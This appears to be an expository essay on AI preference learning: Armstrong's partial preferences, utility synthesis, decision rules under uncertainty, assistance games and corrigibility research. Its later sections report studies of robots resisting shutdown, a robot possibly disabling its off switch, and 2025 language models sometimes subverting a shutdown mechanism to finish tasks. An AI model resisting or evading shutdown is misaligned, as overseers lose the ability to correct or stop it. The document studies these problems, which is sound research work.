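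Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda also starts from comparisons of one thing at a time. He and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, so he looks for them in people's thoughts. He defines a partial preference as a comparison inside a person's mental model that varies one thing and holds the rest fixed, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. He presents this as a choice about what to count as a preference, one that facts about the brain don't dictate. He later revised the formal definition in *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* because the old one couldn't express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is".

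People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Ana isn't thinking about dinner while she reads, but a question would bring it to mind. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong therefore includes the judgments a person would make after a short prompt, such as a friend's question or an email. The person only has to picture the situation and judge it, not answer. Each imagined prompt must be the first in a short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier prompts don't shape the reaction. A prompt can raise a new issue, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but it should change the person as little as possible.

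Nobody could put all these questions to a real person, so an AI system would have to estimate the reactions. Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) imagines someone pricing a small violin under many different prompts. The prices average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the description says "handmade". The system has to decide whether the person values handmade things or just responds warmly to the word. In practice it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. Armstrong suggests learning how the person values objects in general, then using that to correct a single answer. A reader questioned whether first reactions should be protected in this way, because people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer.

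### Combining partial preferences into one utility function

Each partial preference has a weight that represents its strength. Armstrong would reduce the weight of judgments about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may break down. The synthesis then has three main steps:

1. Group similar preferences and extend each group to every possible situation, still judging by the same criterion. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
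2. Combine the groups into one utility function according to their weights, so that conflicting preferences lead to a compromise.
3. Use the person's preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, to adjust the weights.

*Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* gives a formula for the second step. If preference i ranks outcome Hᵢ above Gᵢ with weight wᵢ, the best utility function U makes this sum as small as possible:

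Σ wᵢ (wᵢ − (U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ)))²

Each preference pulls its two outcomes towards a distance equal to its weight, and heavier preferences have more influence. Suppose Ana prefers fish to soup, soup to pasta and fish to pasta, each with a weight of 1. The first two preferences alone would put fish 2 above pasta, while the third alone would put it 1 above. The formula puts fish 4/3 above pasta, with soup halfway between them. Armstrong had earlier added up a separate utility function for each preference, so stating "fish over pasta" would have widened the gap between fish and pasta, even though that preference follows from the other two.

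Here the weight measures both how much better one outcome is and how important it is to get the comparison right. Armstrong thinks these usually go together in people, but one can be high while the other is low, as when Ana is completely sure of a very slight preference.

A meta-preference such as "I want to be more generous" gives more weight to generous preferences. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong ordinary preference, such as love for a particular person. Other meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself, such as a wish for simple principles to count for more. Armstrong has no general solution for meta-preferences that refer to themselves, such as a simple principle that all simple principles should count for less.

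### A robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a robot with untidy preferences. A conveyor belt carries blue eggs (bleggs) and red cubes (rubes) through a room, and the robot can pick them up and put them in bins. Its preferences have these average weights:

| Preference | Rubes | Bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
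| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | None |
| One place on the belt over the next place to the right | 1 | 1 |

Let the floor be worth 0, the right bin x and the wrong bin −x. For rubes, the first row suggests that x is 10, and the next two suggest 12. The formula gives 10.46 for rubes and 8.60 for bleggs.

The belt causes trouble. Every blegg preference is 3 weaker than the matching rube preference, and a weight can't be negative, so the robot has no preference between a blegg on the floor and one on the belt. No chain of preferences connects the belt with the rest of the room. The formula fixes the distances between places on the belt but can't determine how the belt compares with the floor. Armstrong's solution is to give unconnected groups the same average value, in this case 0:

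| Where the blegg is | Value with equal averages | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Left end of the belt | +2 | 0 |
| Second place | +1 | −1 |
| Third place | 0 | −2 |
| Right end of the belt | −1 | −3 |
| Carried out of the room | −2 | −4 |

A blegg at the left end of the belt is now worth more than one on the floor, though the robot never expressed such a preference. This seldom affects what the robot does, because it can still lift the blegg off the belt and put it in a bin. This is the same problem as giving curry the average value of Ana's other dishes, except that here nothing marks the number as a placeholder.

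Two meta-preferences then adjust the result. The first, with a weight of 2, is that only the bins should matter. It cancels the two belt preferences, whose weights are 2 and 1, which removes the strange values. The second, with a weight of 1, is that rubes and bleggs should matter equally. It lowers the rube weights by 1 and raises the blegg weights by 1, which brings the bin values to about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. A third possible meta-preference would subtract the standard deviation from each weight so that uncertain preferences count for less. Applied in full, it would give 9 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs.

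Later, purple cubes and purple eggs arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as partly a rube with a smaller reward, or sort the purple objects into two spare bins between the red and blue ones. All three rules give the same results for every object the robot has seen before. Armstrong leaves the choice to the learning algorithm, the designers' defaults or the robot's meta-preferences. A purple icosahedron is even harder to classify. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, so this robot goes by its sharp edges and treats it more like a rube, but a robot that relied on other features might not.

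Finally, objects appear that resemble nothing the robot knows, along with a button that stops more from arriving. Under the original belt values, the robot loses 4.44 in value if a rube leaves the room and 2 if a blegg does. If a new object might count as half rube and half blegg, ignoring it could lose 3.22, so a cautious robot might give up as much as that to press the button. Once the meta-preference removes the odd values, only the bins matter, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring the object and no longer has a reason to be careful or press the button.

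### Objections to the agenda

A reader asked Armstrong whether his hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people into choices that they later defend to stay consistent. Armstrong answered that it was "a bit of both". He expects answers to vary with wording and timing, but not randomly, so the variation is evidence. Later rationalization doesn't affect his definition, because each imagined prompt comes before any others. In a real conversation, though, earlier answers can influence later ones. The observer can reduce the problem by asking Ana about curry in different ways on different days, and leaving curry unranked if her answers disagree.

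Researchers may also influence answers deliberately. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied whether they could get people to express preferences the way a chosen model assumes. Telling Merker's participants which feature to watch is a mild version of this. It makes their answers easier to interpret, but it also makes them depend partly on what the questioner thought was important.

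Preferences are also hard to extend to unfamiliar cases. Someone can value positive conscious experiences without knowing how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system has any. Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning can't yet solve this. He places the problem in an earlier part of his agenda, which links people's concepts to the world, but placing it there doesn't solve it.

A discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* gives a more practical example. A person who wants to be healthy and a person who wants to keep their organs as they are will make much the same choices today. If technology made it possible to become a healthy cyborg, perhaps only the first would accept. One participant proposed that the system find cases where the plausible generalizations disagree and ask people about those, which is close to choosing questions by information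 gain. The critic replied that people's statements about remote situations are often contradictory and poorly thought out. The proposal should work well for purple cubes, where the robot's owner can say which bin to use, but it is less convincing for questions the person doesn't understand either.

According to the same critique, the agenda has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models with plenty of computing power outperformed systems built from hand-designed features. Another concern in the critique is that people are unreliable about meta-preferences and endorse some principles that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

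Some critics doubt that there are any true preferences to find. They see a preference as part of an observer's description of a person, and a different description would contain different preferences. Armstrong largely accepts this, so he writes of "synthesising" a utility function instead of discovering one. Nobody can then check the result against a right answer, but he argues that even a rough synthesis would rule out the worst outcomes, because people have strong preferences against them. For example, an AI system that abolished human relationships to spare people pain would violate preferences that almost everyone holds. This argument works only if the system gives those preferences enough weight. Armstrong also expects people to reject a machine's account of what they "really" want, and suggests involving them in building that account.

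In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic, whether in describing people, learning about them or deciding what AI systems should do. They use "preferentist" for an approach that models human behaviour as roughly maximizing a utility function and treats maximizing expected utility as the standard of rationality. Armstrong knows that human preferences are not a utility function, but he wants to construct one because he expects it to remain stable if an AI system modifies itself, and because it is easy to transfer between agents and situations.

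Those advantages help the machine's designer, but they don't show that the result represents the person well. In the case of the blegg on the belt, for example, the robot had no preference, but a utility function had to assign a number anyway. A partial order could have left the comparison open, though the robot would then need another rule for how to act when it had no preference.

### Conflicts that comparisons hide

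A person's answers can also be misleading because the questions are too narrow. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) assume that people judge by several priorities, which may conflict. For each comparison, they add up the evidence for each side separately. The person is indifferent if the combined total is small, and conflicted if it is large but the two sides are close.

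Suppose Ana has a preference only if the total is at least 0.2 and the difference is at least half the total. With invented figures, three comparisons look like this:

| Comparison | For the first | For the second | Total | Difference | Ana's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry or fish | 0.40 (excitement) | 0.35 (health) | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflicted |
| Soup in a white bowl or a blue one | 0.05 (looks) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifferent |
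| Fish or pasta | 0.45 (health) | 0.05 (price) | 0.50 | 0.40 | Prefers fish |

The Boltzmann model and similar models use only the difference, so they treat the first two rows as the same. A forced answer therefore won't show that one of the choices was painful.

Flanigan and Si examined how common such conflict is, using interviews from an earlier study in which 20 people each made three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." In simulations, the learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could report conflict or indifference.

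Some priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions, so single comparisons can miss them. Suppose someone must give each of two identical goods to either a relative or a stranger, and gives a weight of 0.9 to sharing equally and 0.1 to favouring the relative. An interviewer asks who should get the first good. Giving it to the relative makes the split equal if the stranger will get the second good, and giving it to the stranger makes the split equal if the relative will get the second. If the person has no reason to expect one more than the other, these considerations cancel, and only the slight favouritism affects the answer. The same happens with the second good.

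The learner concludes that the relative should get everything. That outcome scores 0.10 by the person's own weights, while giving one good to each scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way, no number of separate comparisons can reveal how much it matters.

They propose asking people to state their priorities directly, then interpreting their comparisons in light of those priorities. They have not yet tested this, and turning a stated priority into a formula can be difficult. If Ana says she likes variety, she might mean that she never wants the same dish two days running or that she wants every dish at least once a week, and she may not have decided which.

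An open question can also reveal a preference the observer hasn't considered. Information gain measures only how well a question separates hypotheses the observer already has. Before anyone had thought of turmeric, an observer using it to choose questions would have kept asking about fish, soup and pasta. If the observer had asked Ana what matters to her about dinner, she might have mentioned the jar.

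## Acting on an incomplete model

Suppose an assistant has to serve Ana fish, soup or pasta tonight, before it has finished learning her preferences. The turmeric jar is in the cupboard. The assistant knows only about the first two meals in the notes, so it gives U1 a probability of 0.63, U2 0.28 and U3 0.09. The table shows what each dish would be worth to her and its largest possible regret, which is the loss compared with the best dish.

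| Dish | Under U1 | Under U2 | Under U3 | Expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Soup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Pasta | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 2 |

(The expected utilities use unrounded probabilities.)

### Four rules for choosing

An assistant that maximises expected utility serves the fish. This rule always gives an answer, but it assumes that the probabilities are roughly right and that a unit of utility means the same under every hypothesis. It also settles any trade-off that Ana is torn about.

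A more cautious rule, which decision theorists call maximality, rejects a dish only if some other dish beats it under every remaining hypothesis. It suits an agent who really has several utilities, since it needs no weights. Here it rejects nothing, not even soup, which beats fish under U3 and pasta under U1. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, keeps only dishes that are best under at least one hypothesis. This removes soup, but the assistant must still choose between fish and pasta.

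Maximality can also lead to a bad result over a series of choices. Suppose Ana prefers lemon fish to plain fish and finds curry incomparable with both. An assistant could swap her lemon fish for curry, then the curry for plain fish. The rule permits each swap, but she ends up with a dinner she likes less than the first. To prevent this, the assistant has to remember which options it has already given up.

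Minimising the largest regret requires no probabilities, only a list of hypotheses and a common scale. In Ana's case, all three dishes have a largest regret of 2. If the assistant ignores hypotheses with a probability below 0.1, it excludes U3 and chooses fish, which has no regret under the remaining hypotheses. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The choice between two dishes can also depend on a third that isn't served. Suppose fish is worth 3 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, while soup is worth 1 under both. The largest regret is 1 for fish and 2 for soup, so the assistant serves fish. Now add a curry worth −1 under the first hypothesis and 4 under the second. The largest regrets become 4 for fish, 3 for soup and 4 for curry, so the assistant serves soup instead.

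The assistant can also defer to Ana by letting her choose. This assumes she is available and chooses reasonably well. How well it works depends on why her choices look random. If they follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and the randomness comes from mistakes, her choice from the three dishes is worth 1.58 on average, less than the 1.83 the assistant expects from serving fish. If the randomness instead reflects things only she knows, such as a sore throat, her choice is worth about 2.41.

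Asking a question is a smaller step than handing over the decision. A correct answer to "Fish or pasta?" would settle tonight's dinner, because one of those two is best under each hypothesis. The assistant could then always serve a dish worth 2, so the question would be worth 2 − 1.83 = 0.17. If she answers as carelessly as she chooses dinner, the question is worth nothing, because even after the answer "pasta" all three hypotheses would be equally likely and fish would still have the highest expected utility.

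### How a wrong model discourages questions

Suppose the assistant has also seen the five soup dinners and has never heard of turmeric. As described earlier, it gives U3 a probability of 0.95 and U1 only 0.05. Pasta now has an expected utility of 1.90, so the assistant serves pasta and expects asking Ana to add only about 0.10. If interrupting her lowers utility by 0.15, the assistant would have asked after two meals but doesn't ask after seven.

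With the jar away, U1 may well be the correct description of her tastes. In that case, pasta is worth 0 to her and fish would have been worth 2. Asking her would have been worth 2, about 20 times the assistant's estimate, because her answer would have changed the dinner. The extra evidence has made the assistant wrong about her tastes and less willing to ask about them.

Asking Ana might not be enough. If the assistant assumes that she is as careless in her answers as in her choices, her reply of "fish" lowers the probability of U3 only to 0.73. The assistant would then overrule her and serve the pasta.

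Minimising regret does somewhat better here. If the assistant drops U2, whose probability is now 0.0004, the largest regret is 1 for soup and 2 for each of the other dishes, so the rule chooses soup. Soup would be worth 1 to Ana under U1. The rule helps because it doesn't use the misleading probabilities, but it would not help if the assistant had also dropped U1.

### Assistance games

So far Ana has behaved as though nobody were learning from her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the mathematics of the assistance games mentioned earlier. The person and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the person knows.

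In one example, a person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If it considers every value of θ equally likely, 90 of either item has an expected value of 45. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot should make 50 of each.

Before the robot acts, the person can make two items as a demonstration. Suppose θ, the value of a paperclip, is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that sees two paperclips may conclude that the person strongly favours them and make 90, which are worth only 46.8. If the person makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person then loses 0.04 on the demonstration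 but gains 3.2 from what the robot makes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot weren't there is not always the best way for a person to teach it. An assistant that treats a demonstration meant to teach as ordinary behaviour is using the wrong choice model. They also show that the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history, because at least one optimal pair of strategies for the person and the robot depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ.

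### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

A robot that pursues a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their robot can act at once, propose the action and let a person decide, or switch itself off.

Suppose the robot is thinking of cooking curry, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or −5 to Ana. Switching off is worth 0.

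| Robot's action | If curry is worth 10 | If curry is worth −5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook it at once | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana makes no mistakes, she stops the robot exactly when the curry would be bad for her. In general, if U is the value of the action,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do without her. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same argument shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

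Ana's mistakes weaken the case for deferring to her. If she gives the wrong response with probability e, deferring is worth 5 − 7.5e, so the robot should defer only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. That threshold falls to about 5 per cent if the robot is 90 per cent sure she will love the curry, and a robot that is certain should not defer if she makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

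A designer could make the robot defer more by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but the robot would then be less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The argument also depends on the robot learning about the action only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

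### When the robot's model is wrong

The case for deferring relies on the robot's probabilities, so it can fail when they are wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the person's preferences from them and may disobey. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot does better than one that obeys every order.

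In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and still did better than a blindly obedient one. This is a reason to give an assistant a column for turmeric before anyone knows whether turmeric matters, though Ana's case showed that sorting out many such columns takes a lot of evidence.

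Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to take the ordered action. If the robot has the right features, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, the test helped when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise. The test would not have caught the error about Ana, because if she ordered soup instead of fish ten times with the jar out, U3 would explain every order.

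*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how harmful errors in a robot's model of a person's preferences can be. They can make the robot incorrigible, meaning that it does not accept correction, such as an order to shut down. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot considers only two possible values for the risky action, 2 and 54, so no order can convince it that shutting down would be better.

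The person loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since the most they can gain is 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever they order. If the robot is built to obey shutdown orders automatically, the expected value rises to 0.9, because the person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works, if it can. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot that works properly will then switch itself off.

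*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises earlier results on shutdown resistance to agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In its setting, shutting down earns the agent a reward of 0, while states that people consider catastrophic earn a small positive reward, so the error again favours continuing to operate.

Defenders of value learning can reply that no design is safe against every error, and that Milli's extra features make some errors less likely. Carey answers that the designers would have to get the whole prior and reward model right, whereas a shutdown mechanism should need only one small, carefully checked component. This is a good argument for having a shutdown mechanism, although Carey's own examples show that it is hard to build one the robot has no reason to avoid.

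### People who are torn look irrational

The off-switch argument also assumes that the person has a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens without that assumption. In their version of the game, the person first sends the robot a set of choices, from which it learns her utility. The robot then compares a new option with the status quo. With a single utility, the value of deferring depends on two things:

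| Person | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | As good as the best alternative | Always best |
| Sometimes makes mistakes | Never best | Depends on the numbers |

In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Robots that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did. If communicating lowers the utility, a robot that is certain of the utility never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

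Now suppose Ana has two utilities, taste and health, and somebody forces her to choose between fish and curry. The proof that she will look irrational goes as follows:

1. Let d₁ be curry's advantage in taste and d₂ its advantage in health, which may be negative. She resolves the conflict by giving taste a weight w, and takes the curry if wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂ is above 0.
2. She doesn't use exactly the same weight each time. It varies around an average t, with a small standard deviation τ, roughly following a bell curve.
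3. The weighted sum therefore also follows a bell curve, with mean td₁ + (1 − t)d₂ and standard deviation τ|d₁ − d₂|.
4. The probability that she takes the curry is Φ of the mean divided by the standard deviation, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone with a single utility who makes random mistakes has a choice probability of the same form.

For example, suppose curry is 4 better for taste and 3 worse for health, and her weight on taste averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, with the rest of the weight on health. Curry's overall advantage then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so she takes it 76 per cent of the time. If curry were 0.5 better on both counts, its average advantage would be the same but she would take it every time, so her apparent mistakes come from the conflict between taste and health.

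A robot that models her with one utility, and is certain of it, values the curry at 0.5 more than the fish. It values letting her choose at only 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 more than the fish, because it counts each choice of fish as an error. So it serves the curry without asking, although fish was a reasonable choice. Benavoli and colleagues therefore think that using forced comparisons to align language models is flawed from the start.

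Their remedy is to let people report that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn a vector of utilities. They prove that if the person makes no mistakes, no alternative beats deferring on every utility. But when curry is better for taste and fish for health, no alternative beats serving the curry immediately on every utility either. The robot may defer but doesn't have to, so a designer who wants it to leave such choices to Ana must add a rule requiring it to defer. If Ana is torn and also makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of her utilities still has no reason to defer.

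The proof also depends on how she makes forced choices. Benavoli and colleagues expect similar results from other mechanisms, but someone who always used the same weight would look perfectly consistent. Their game also assumes a correct prior, so it doesn't resolve Carey's objection. They acknowledge work by Garber and colleagues in which the guarantees fail because the person and the robot have different beliefs about the world.

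For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter kind of deference, in which the agent ranks options first by whether they comply with the instruction and compares their other merits only when they are equally compliant. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A fixed bonus for complying would not reliably prevent this, since enough unfinished tasks could outweigh it, and an infinite bonus would make every task look equally good. Their model leaves out time, so it doesn't cover a robot that acts early to stop anyone from giving the instruction.

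### An assistant that learned to help build houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train an assistant for a game based on Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

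AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict, from what has happened so far, which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, it uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and picks a promising one. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict the goal and act on it at the same time, built almost nothing because most of its early guesses lost points. Even its best version built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent and reduced the number of actions the simulated person took from 200 to 158.

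The choice model also mattered here. Simulated builders that maximised reward finished about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. A model that combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play finished 44 per cent. An assistant trained with that model saved the simulated person about 65 of 245 actions.

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

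The assistant isn't guaranteed to play well. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), earlier algorithms of this kind perform well in practice, but nobody had proved that they learn to play optimally. The building game is also easier than Ana's kitchen in that the person has a complete plan that never changes. Every block is therefore either right or wrong, and the assistant never has to decide what to do about a preference the person hasn't formed.
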